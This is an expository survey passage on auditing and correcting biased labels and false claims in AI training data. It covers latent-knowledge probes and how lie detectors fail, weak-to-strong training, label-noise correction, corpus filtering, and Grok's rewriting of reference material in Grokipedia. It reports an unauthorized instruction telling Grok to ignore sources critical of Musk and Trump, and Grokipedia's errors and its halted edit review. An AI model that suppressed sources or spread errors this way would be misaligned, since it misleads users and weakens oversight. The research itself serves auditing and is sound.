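Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe with no correct answers at all. They called it contrast-consistent search. It takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). It records the activations for both versions and subtracts the average for each, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

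$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In a further test, the team put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. That stability would be useful to an auditor who can't rely on a model's answers.

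The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so the team chose the reading that scored better against the correct answers. The agreement rates between raters had the same ambiguity.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, a probe that outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero. The property could equally be whether the statement is true or whether the government says it is. A government that affirms a statement also denies its negation, so its position passes the consistency test just as the truth does.

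The proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still tend to find the truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", at random to the end of film reviews. The probes had been good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but with the added words they did no better than chance, and many learned to detect the added word instead. When the text gave a character's opinion of the review, the probes learned that opinion. In another experiment, the text described only the character's general attitude to companies, and almost half of the probes still learned the character's view on questions about companies. Simpler methods without labels also detected the added words and stated opinions.

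Newer methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several on political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political stance, and the two were uncorrelated. Most methods picked up the stance even when the task was to judge accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding some training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly. An auditor using such a method to find false political labels could end up with a list of labels from one side.

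Training a probe on known truths and lies does not fully solve this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions twice, once normally and once in a role whose beliefs contradict the facts. The 15 roles included a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They then tested eight existing probes on the resulting 8,916 answers. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers both appeared in the context of the role, so that the context no longer indicated which answers were false.

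To see what the probes had learned, the team built three more tests. In one, the false answer was the more likely continuation; in another, it matched a character's beliefs; in the third, it obeyed an instruction that the true answer broke. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. Many had learned to detect answers that were likely or followed instructions, which are usually also the true ones. This is a serious flaw in an audit of official claims, because a censored model's false answer often has both properties. The team's own probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall.

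### Students that outperform their teachers

A model's own knowledge can also help it resist wrong labels during training. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the much larger GPT-4 on those labels. In some settings, GPT-4 became more accurate than GPT-2, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization. GPT-2 stood in for human supervisors who might one day have to train systems more capable than themselves.

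One explanation is that the student learns from the labels which task to perform and relies on its pretraining for the harder parts. Moniri and Hassani prove that this can happen in a simple network. If this explanation is right, a student should gain most when it knows things its teacher does not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this pattern across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. They also found, as the research on AI raters did, that more capable models share more of their mistakes, so a student is less likely to know what its teacher gets wrong. A student that absorbed the same official account as its teacher has no knowledge to correct it with.

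Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied students that learn from teachers trained on skewed data, such as a classifier that has seen cows mostly in pastures and camels mostly in deserts and so relies partly on the background. They proved that, in a simplified model, a student with enough teacher-labelled examples always beats the teacher if unusual cases are equally common in the teacher's training data and the student's. If the shares differ, the student may fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited data, so balancing only the student's data can reduce its advantage. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results on several image datasets, without anyone having to identify which cases were unusual.

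Their teacher, however, learned from labels that were correct apart from random noise. The selection of examples was skewed, but a police force or a ministry can also make the labels themselves wrong. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses teachers whose labels are biased. In its framework, ordinary fine-tuning does not converge on the truth, however many of these labels are used. The student may still improve on the teacher, but some of the bias remains. As Li and Cai's analysis showed, how much remains depends on what the student can represent.

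A teacher's activations can help decide which of its labels to use. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher's activations whether the teacher's answer was correct. They trained it on one set of exam questions with known answers, then used it to select the teacher's most trustworthy labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. The table shows results for a student with 13 billion parameters. Its teacher had one billion and averaged 43.1% on the same tests.

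| Labels used to train the student | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% |
| The teacher's most trusted labels | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Selection recovered nearly all the benefit of correct labels. But the method needs checked labels from a related dataset, and it worked less well when the type of task changed, such as from exam questions to chess. Also, the wrong labels were mistakes a weak model made on exam questions, and a model that has learned a false official claim may show no sign of difficulty when it repeats the claim.

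### Suppressed answers and missing ones

The censored-model study used questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that their models normally got right. Both studies therefore tested knowledge that a model has but does not express. They did not test models that had never seen evidence against a claim.

Two models can both wrongly blame German troops for the Katyn massacre after different training. The first was trained on both the Soviet account and the correct one, then fine-tuned to give the Soviet one. It resembles the censored Chinese models, and elicitation may recover the correct answer. The second was trained only on Soviet reference works. Even a perfect probe will show that this model represents German guilt as true, because nothing in its training suggested otherwise.

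The third model was trained on both accounts, but three quarters of the texts gave the Soviet one, and no later training discouraged the other. If it gives the Soviet account a probability of 75%, that figure does not conceal a different estimate. Friedl and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it is the one the model considers most probable and "truthful" if it is correct. The model's answer that German troops were responsible is therefore honest but not truthful. A sufficiently capable model's honest answers are also truthful when it is in a position to work out the right answer, but a lopsided corpus may prevent that.

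An auditor can't rely on a detector's confidence to determine which kind of model they have. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and given the value judgments middling scores, but none of the methods tested did so reliably. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a test using an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The researchers asked a model which poems were better without disclosing this preference. Their method did no better than guessing, because the desired answer was not in the model.

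Recovering a correct answer from a model without supplying any information about the topic is good evidence that the model already contained it. Failing to recover one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the method may have been too weak. If the training data is public, an auditor can search it for accounts that contradict the false answer. If there are none, the model probably can't help correct that claim, and the correction has to come from another source.

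However, a model can sometimes infer what no text states. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers worked out its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. The letters and diaries found with the bodies at Katyn stopped in the spring of 1940, more than a year before German troops reached the area. A capable model that had read an inventory of those papers might conclude that the Soviet account was false, even if every text in its training data that named a culprit named Germany.

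## How can biased labels be corrected before training?

An audit can show that labels are wrong in a consistent direction without showing which ones, as with the 40 ill patients in group 2 whom the hospital records mark as healthy. A developer can then change the labels, the way training uses them, or the model's inputs. Each method relies on different information, and most can make a model worse if that information is wrong.

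| Method | What changes | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Individual labels | The right answer for each suspect example |
| Deleting | The set of examples | Which labels are wrong, and that the remaining examples are still representative |
| Correcting the loss | How training compares predictions with labels | How often each true answer turns into each recorded one |
| Reweighting | How much each example counts | Some fact about the true labels, such as each group's true rate |
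| Changing the target | The outcome that the model predicts | A measured outcome closer to the one that matters |
| Restricting the inputs | The information that the model receives | Which inputs bear on the target and which mainly reflect the institution's behaviour |

### Relabelling and deleting

Relabelling the 40 missed patients as ill would restore group 2's rate of illness to 20%. Deleting them would leave 60 ill patients among 460, or 13%, barely above the 12% in the original records. When all the errors run in one direction, deletion removes the cases that the records undercount, so most of the bias remains even if the detector finds every error.

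An imperfect detector can do more damage. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, single out examples where errors are so common that the most likely recorded label differs from the most likely true one. Suppose a clinic misses 60% of the cases of some illness in one group. Most patients in that group who plainly have the illness are then labeled "healthy", so a model trained on those labels predicts "healthy" for them. A filter that deletes every label that disagrees with the model's prediction will delete the 40% that are correct, just as it would delete a correct minority of statements about Katyn.

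Deleting examples is safer when label errors are rare and go in both directions, or when an example has no right answer, as with many of the chatbot ratings that Yeh and Li removed.

Relabelling by hand is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prove in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) that a model trained on faulty labels can still identify some of the faults if the chance of an error depends only on the true class. If records label a share $m$ of ill patients as healthy and a share $f$ of healthy patients as ill, a label is suspect when the model gives it a probability below $(1 - |m - f|)/2$.

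With $m$ at 30% and $f$ at zero, that threshold is 35%. A "healthy" label falls below it only if the patient's true chance of illness is above 93%, so the rule doesn't change the label in less obvious cases. It would also change some "ill" labels to "healthy", although every "ill" label in this example is correct. The theorem concerns the most likely answer for patients with the same recorded features, and an individual patient may be an exception. In practice, Zheng and colleagues choose the threshold without knowing the error rates. They warn that selecting trusted examples too aggressively can accumulate errors that later training cannot undo. A survey, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describes a gentler version that trains on a blend of the recorded label and the model's prediction.

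### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows how often the records are wrong can leave the labels alone and allow for the errors during training. Natarajan and three colleagues developed this approach for two classes in 2013, and Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended it to any number. Their method uses a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. If records miss 30% of ill patients and never mark a healthy patient as ill, the matrix is

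$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is for ill patients and the bottom row for healthy ones. The columns are the labels "ill" and "healthy".

In forward correction, the model estimates the true probability of illness, $p$. The training procedure multiplies the model's estimates by $T$ to get the probability of each recorded label, here $0.7p$ for "ill", and compares the result with the actual label. If 42% of patients of a certain kind are labeled "ill", the loss is smallest when $0.7p = 0.42$, so the model learns a true probability of 60%.

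Backward correction adjusts the loss with the inverse matrix, $T^{-1}$. Let $\ell_I$ be the ordinary loss if the right answer is "ill" and $\ell_H$ the loss if it is "healthy". A "healthy" label still counts as $\ell_H$, but an "ill" label now counts as $(\ell_I - 0.3\,\ell_H)/0.7$. Averaged over the recording errors, an ill patient then contributes

$$0.7 \times \frac{\ell_I - 0.3\,\ell_H}{0.7} + 0.3\,\ell_H = \ell_I$$

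which is what a correct label would have contributed. The negative term can make training unstable, and forward correction usually did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

For any pair of error rates, a recorded probability $r$ implies a true probability of

$$p = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

The correction is only as accurate as the assumed error rates. If the records miss 10% of ill patients instead of 30%, a recorded probability of 42% implies a true one of 47%. At a miss rate of 40%, it implies 70%. A hospital that treats patients above a 50% cut-off would treat this patient only if the miss rate were above 16%. Bakshi and Maity showed that the error rates usually can't be determined from the recorded labels alone, so the developer needs checked labels to estimate them. The formula also fails when the records miss every true case, as in a dataset where every label blames German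 troops for the Katyn massacre, because $1 - m - f$ is then zero or less.

Patrini and colleagues tested how much a poor estimate of the matrix harms forward correction by adding errors to the labels. In the image datasets, they changed 60% of the labels in some or all classes, replacing each class's label with that of one particular wrong class. In the film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. They then applied forward correction with either the true matrix or one estimated from the faulty labels.

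| Dataset | Accuracy with no correction | With the true matrix | With the estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 71.4% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

They estimated the matrix by finding the images that a network most confidently assigned to each class, assuming those images belonged to that class, and reading the error rates from the network's probabilities for the other classes. This worked well with two classes but failed with a hundred.

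The team also used Clothing1M, which has a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors and 50,000 more with checked labels. Correcting the loss raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, although the team estimated the matrix from images that had both noisy and checked labels. Training on the 50,000 checked labels alone gave 75.2%. Training on the million with correction and then on the 50,000 gave 80.4%, but the team did not try the same sequence without correction, so the correction may have contributed little to that result. A developer who has checked labels should train on them as well as use them to estimate error rates.

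### Why correction can fail with the right error rates

Loss correction can give poor results even when $T$ is known exactly. Researchers have often blamed poor results on bad estimates of $T$, so Feng and colleagues tested forward correction with the exact matrix. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose early in training, then fell until it was no better than that of a network trained without correction.

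In the clinic with a 30% miss rate, for example, 42 of 100 similar patients are labelled "ill". If the model has to give all of them the same probability, the corrected loss is lowest at 60%, the true rate of illness. But a large network can memorise each patient and give each one a different probability. The corrected loss for a patient labelled "ill" is $-\log(0.7p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1$, and for one labelled "healthy" it is $-\log(1 - 0.7p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0$. The network therefore minimises the loss by reproducing every recorded label, including the wrong ones. The theorems behind loss correction apply to unlimited data, but in practice each example usually has only one label and the network is large enough to memorise it.

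Feng and colleagues add that a faulty label carries less information than a correct one, and that knowing the error rates does not recover the lost information. The accuracy of their corrected models rose steadily as they increased the number of labels per image from one to ten, though ten labels from the same biased office would not help in this way.

Anything that discourages memorising the labels should help. Patrini and colleagues' good result on MNIST was probably due in part to a small network, a limited number of passes through the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Feng and colleagues combined forward correction with a network already trained on unlabelled images and with mixup, which trains on blends of two examples. On CIFAR-10 with 90% label noise, this reached 82.5% accuracy when they kept the pretrained part fixed, compared with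 42.9% for forward correction alone. But on Clothing1M the same approach reached only 61.9%, worse than no correction. Allowing the pretrained part to change raised this to 72.2%, still below the 74.8% of a method that selects examples it classifies as correctly labelled.

### Error rates that differ between groups

A single transition matrix is unsuitable for correcting label bias because it assumes the same error rates for every group. In the hospital example, the records miss 40 of the 200 ill patients across both groups, or 20%. Dividing the two groups' recorded illness rates, 20% and 12%, by 0.8 would raise them to 25% and 15%. The true rates are equal, so the correction would widen a false gap from eight percentage points to ten.

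Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give each group $g$ its own error rates, $m_g$ and $f_g$. The corrected loss for a positive label becomes

$$\frac{(1 - f_g)\,\ell_+ - m_g\,\ell_-}{1 - m_g - f_g}$$

and the loss for a negative label has the same form with the roles reversed. When the rates are unknown, they run confident learning within each group to estimate them. They also adjust the fairness conditions that they impose on the model, because those conditions use the same faulty labels.

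In one test, researchers flipped between 10% and 55% of the labels in a dataset of re-arrests, at different rates for Black and White men and women. All the models in the table had to satisfy a fairness condition. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in a model's true-positive or false-positive rate.

| Training labels and method | Accuracy | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
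| Original labels | 66.0% | 5.9 points |
| Faulty labels, no correction | 53.7% | 12.9 points |
| Faulty labels, corrected with the true rates | 65.7% | 0.9 points |
| Faulty labels, corrected with estimated rates | 58.8% | 2.5 points |

The method was less reliable in other tests. On a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, correcting with the true error rates widened the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points, perhaps because the dataset is so small. When the team applied the correction with estimated error rates to an income dataset without planting any errors, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points. That dataset's original labels may contain some bias, but the test had to treat them as correct.

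Imposing a fairness condition without correcting the labels can also make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in the income dataset and required the model to have equal true-positive rates for men and women. Accuracy for men, whose labels were untouched, fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, and accuracy for women fell from 91.6% to 88.3%.

The same condition can work if errors run in only one direction. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses records that miss some positive cases in one group but contain no false positives. It proves that, under certain assumptions, requiring equal true-positive rates leads to the best possible classifier. In the hospital example, everyone labelled "ill" really is ill, so the true-positive rate measured on the records is accurate. Requiring equal false-positive rates would fail, because a perfect model would flag the 40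 missed patients in group 2 and the records would count them as false positives. The measured false-positive rate would be 9% in group 2 and zero in group 1. So a developer needs to know the direction of the errors before choosing a fairness condition.

### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting keeps every label but gives some more weight. To raise group 2's recorded rate of illness to 20%, a developer could count each "ill" label in that group 1.83 times. The 60 patients labeled ill would then count as 110, alongside the 440 labeled healthy, so they would make up 20% of the weighted total. This requires no estimate of the miss rate, but the developer has to know that 20% is the right figure.

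Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, turn this idea into a general method. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness condition, such as equal rates of positive labels across groups. They also assume that whoever produced the recorded labels was trying to be accurate, so that these labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. (They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) From these assumptions they derive

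$$P_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{recorded}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(x, y)\Big)$$

where each function $c_k$ expresses one fairness condition and $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the correction. To find the strengths, the method trains a model and checks its predictions against the conditions. If the model predicts too few positives for a group, the method gives that group's positive labels more weight and its negative labels less, then trains again.

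Jiang and Nachum preferred reweighting training examples to changing their labels, partly because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data. They tested the method on MNIST after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". A model trained on the faulty labels was 88.2% accurate. Reweighting to make the model predict "2" about 10% of the time raised accuracy to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels.

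That model's developers knew that about 10% of the digits were 2s. Nobody has such a figure for most social data, and the fairness condition that replaces it may be false. If 12% of group 2 really were ill, its records would be correct, and the weights would make the data overstate illness in the group. Neither the records alone nor standard fairness benchmarks can show whether the condition is true. On one set of re-arrest records, the method nearly eliminated the gap in predicted rates but raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. The error rate measures disagreement with the suspect labels, so the increase could mean that the predictions became less accurate or that the correction worked.

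When the aim is equal rates across groups, the assumption about the labeller also implies that bias multiplied the *odds* of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. A labeller who misses 40% of ill patients at random instead multiplies the *probability* by 0.6. A patient in group 2 with a true 70% chance of illness then has a recorded chance of 42%, and weighting the "ill" labels by 1.83 raises this to 57%, which is above a 50% cut-off but still below the true 70%. The assumption fits an examiner with an unconscious prejudice better than a ministry that deliberately publishes a false account.

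### Changing the target

When a label records the wrong quantity, developers may be able to train the model to predict a different one. The makers of the care-management software, for example, tested an index of health and cost in place of cost alone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a way to compare candidate labels by how easily a model learns from each group's data. With cost as the label, the difference between Black and White patients on this measure was 0.47 among those with the highest predicted costs. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not distinguishable from zero, though differences remained among lower-risk patients.

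Changing the target requires another measured outcome, rather than the estimate of error rates that loss correction and reweighting require. That outcome can have its own bias, as the count of chronic conditions does.

### Removing inputs

If the developer has only the biased label, giving the model less information can make it more accurate about the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues state when this happens. Let $Y$ be the target, $Y'$ the recorded label, $Z$ an input that the developer might remove and $X$ the remaining inputs. Provided that the prediction is linear in $Z$, removing it helps if

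$$\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) = -\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

In words, among people with the same values for the other inputs, $Z$ is positively correlated with the recorded outcome but negatively correlated with the real one, or the reverse. Neighbourhood can have this property in arrest data, because heavier policing raises the number of arrests per offence. When the model uses $Z$ to fit the records more closely, its predictions move further from the real outcome.

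The team also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health-spending data. One model predicted future costs from 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and another used only the 128 inputs that described current health. At every programme size, the second model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, but it also brings differences in access to care into the predictions.

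Developers can calculate how $Z$ relates to the recorded label, but they need true labels to calculate how $Z$ relates to the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a subset of people. Even if the subset is too small for training, developers can use it to find out which set of inputs works better. If they can't collect true labels, they can simulate the target under a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the choice of inputs changes.

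### Replacing the text with a rubric

Developers can't use the opposite-sign rule to decide how to handle an essay or a letter of recommendation. Models usually receive such documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Nobody chose what each number stands for, so developers can't simply remove the ones that reveal an applicant's gender.

Isley and colleagues studied this problem with 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the team treated these scores as the truth. They created biased scores by adding $b$ points, on average, to men's scores and subtracting $b$ from women's, with $b$ ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the biased scores and selected the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores.

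The first models used about 1,000 numbers per application, mostly from ordinary embeddings, and had no field for gender. But a separate model could predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, meaning it would correctly rank a randomly chosen man and woman 99.6% of the time.

To measure the resulting bias, the team had language models rewrite each application in a man's version and a woman's version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The average difference between their predicted scores closely followed a formula that the team had derived:

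$$\text{bias} = -0.67 + 2b \times 0.912$$

The 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the apparent gender of the application. At $b = 2.5$, the formula gives men a 3.9-point advantage, which is large given that most applicants score between 10 and 17. The share of women in the selected group fell to almost zero, and the group's average true score also fell because weaker men displaced stronger women.

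The −0.67 means the model slightly favoured women even when the team had added no advantage for men. According to the team, the embeddings left out some qualities that the officers valued and that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute for them.

Isley and colleagues considered three established remedies:

- Making the inputs statistically independent of gender would force the selected group to have the same gender balance as the applicants, even if one gender was better qualified. The team rejected this without testing it.
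- Removing names, pronouns and other cues before creating the embeddings lowered the AUC for gender only to 81.2%, so a model could still learn much of the bias.
- Averaging the predictions for the man's and woman's versions removed the measured bias, but it also removed the 0.67-point difference in women's favour, which had stood in for real qualities. The model selected fewer women and a less academically prepared group than the rubric described below.

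The researchers based their own method on what admissions officers say they look for. They worked with the programme's staff to draw up a rubric of 396 items: 335 on academic record, 39 on letters of recommendation, 14 on essays and 8 on work history. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each item. The prediction model's only inputs were those scores, which included no demographic information.

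The rubric models showed almost no bias between the two versions of an application at any value of $b$. Of the models tested, they selected the groups with the most even gender balance and the highest true scores, and the share of women stayed stable even under strong bias. They predicted the original scores more accurately than models with ordinary embeddings, which were better at predicting the *biased* scores. Adding the embeddings to the rubric made predictions of the original scores worse, as the opposite-sign rule would suggest.

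The test favors the rubric in two ways. The "true" scores came from the admissions office that helped write the rubric, so the rubric was likely to capture what those scores rewarded. The planted bias also depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out, whereas real bias may affect how officers weigh a legitimate criterion. If they undervalue public service because women do more of it, a rubric model will learn to undervalue it too, as the team acknowledges. In some settings the method takes months of experts' time, and it prevents a model from using group membership where it is relevant, as it may be in medicine.

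### Choosing a method from the available evidence

The evidence that a developer has, or can afford to collect, should decide the method:

1. Name the target and look for a measured outcome closer to it than the current label. If there is one, change the target before trying to repair the old label.
2. Have people check a random sample from each suspect group, topic or source, and record the direction of every error. Set aside some of these checked labels for the final comparison.
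3. If reviewers can establish the right answers and the suspect labels are few enough to review, relabel them. Delete an example only if it has no usable answer, or if errors are rare, run in both directions and don't fall mainly on one group.
4. If there are too many to review, use the sample to estimate error rates for each group. Correct the loss with those rates if errors within a group seem unrelated to people's other features. Repeat the training with the lowest and highest plausible rates, and stop before the network memorises the labels.
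5. If individual labels can't be checked but an independent source, such as a health survey, gives each group's true rate, reweight the examples to match it. A belief that the rates ought to be equal is not enough.
6. If neither error rates nor true rates are available, remove inputs that mainly reflect the institution's behaviour, or build a rubric with people who know the task. Simulate several plausible forms of bias to see whether the choice holds up.
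7. Compare the corrected model with an uncorrected one on the checked labels set aside earlier. Agreement with the original labels can't show whether the correction worked.

A developer needs checked labels, independent rates or a defensible account of how the errors arose to have a basis for choosing a correction. Without any of these, the model can still predict what the institution will record, but its documentation should describe the output that way, for example as "predicted re-arrest" instead of "risk of reoffending".

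## What can be done about false claims in a corpus or a finished model?

A false claim in a pretraining corpus may appear on thousands of pages, which the developer has to delete or rewrite. After training, the claim is in the model's parameters, and the developer has to correct it there.

### Filtering by source and topic

The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, mostly in 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they filtered the data for Russian state propaganda, which they believe no developer had done before.

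The team first applied blacklists of web domains to every language. The lists cover state outlets that the European Union has banned since March 2022, sites that Latvia's media regulator has blocked, and the Pravda network. The team regards this step as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

The remaining Russian text contained a good deal of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, as one would expect if official wording spreads well beyond official sites. The team therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they tend to share. It deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, removing about 5% of the Russian documents.

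Bergmanis and colleagues applied this second step only to Russian because of Russian law. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and another law restricts what people may say about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects leans towards the state's view partly because the state punishes other views. The team adds that its other languages come from media environments where several views can compete, but this description is too generous to some of them, including Serbian. Government-controlled outlets supply 6.7% of the Latin-script Serbian pages in FineWeb-2, one of TildeOpen's sources, and Serbian got no topic filter.

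Nobody has measured the effect of the filtering. Training a second model without it would have cost too much, and the team did not test the model for political bias. The team warns that TildeOpen may still repeat Russian propaganda. A cheaper test would be to continue training two copies of a small model, one on filtered Russian text and one on unfiltered, and ask both about Ukraine in Russian.

The losses are easier to see. A domain blacklist also removes the football results and texts of laws that state outlets publish. The topic rule applies whether or not a document is true, so it could easily delete both the Soviet account of Katyn and a Russian article about Moscow's 1990 admission, since both concern history and war. The model would then have to answer Russian questions about Katyn from what it had learned in other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have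 lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. A model trained on little propaganda may also be worse at recognising it, or at telling a user what the Russian government claims.

Developers could keep some of these pages in the corpus by restoring the attribution, for example by adding "Russian state television reported that...". They can do this only when they know a page's origin.

### Rewriting the corpus

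In 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, proposed correcting the text instead of deleting it. He wanted Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", after which xAI would retrain the model on the result, The Decoder reported. In his 20 June post, Musk said that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*).

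Rewriting can fix one false sentence and keep the rest of the page, but what gets changed depends on which statements the model classifies as false. Suppose that 5,000 of a corpus's 100,000 statements are false. A model that corrects 80% of them and makes 2% of the true ones false leaves 1,000 old errors and adds 1,900 new ones, so the total falls to 2,900. If it makes 5% of the true statements false, the total rises to 5,750. At this correction rate, rewriting reduces the number of errors only if the model makes less than about 4.2% of the true statements false.

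On disputed subjects, using a model to rewrite a corpus can do more harm than the error count suggests, because it can also erase the evidence of the errors. Suppose three quarters of the documents about the Katyn massacre falsely blame German troops. If the model considers that account likelier and rewrites the other quarter to match, every document will repeat it, and an auditor will have lost the best lead for finding the error.

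Whoever instructs the model also has great influence over the result. According to The Decoder, an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions in February 2025 so that it would ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said nobody had authorised it. A company can reverse such an instruction in a chatbot within minutes, but in a rewriting project it would affect every relevant page and every model later trained on those pages.

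### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, is the closest thing so far to Musk's plan. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. According to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), Musk said that programmers had told the model to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete".

*What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Grokipedia with Wikipedia, describes Grokipedia's articles as much longer but often highly derivative. They also cite many more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or have blacklisted. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta, a researcher of online influence, quotes figures from the news site Indicator showing that nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles compared relied on blacklisted sources, against 2.0% for Wikipedia. Indicator also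 found that more than half of Grokipedia's entries largely follow Wikipedia, while Grok had significantly rewritten a smaller share, often on sensitive topics, to favour a particular narrative. An average over the whole encyclopedia would therefore understate the slant on sensitive topics, where it matters most.

These audits judge sources by Wikipedia's own ratings, which Musk considers biased, and a source rated unreliable is sometimes right. It is better to check statements against facts that somebody knows first-hand. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the 5,600-word Grokipedia article about him, or one every 175 words. The article was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Grok seemed to have invented only seven of the errors. A second Grokipedia article merged his career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's article on him had 700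 words and no errors. DiResta's Grokipedia entry originally repeated a false claim from an outside source that her team had censored 22 million tweets. Two people's biographies are too small a sample to estimate an error rate for six million articles. Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details that Wikipedia lacks and with adding balance to some articles.

Errors in a reference work matter less if somebody corrects them. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits to 34,519 Grokipedia pages and found no decision on any of them in the preceding three months. The last approvals dated from around 24 April 2026. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. Before the halt, Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual corrections,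 often within minutes.

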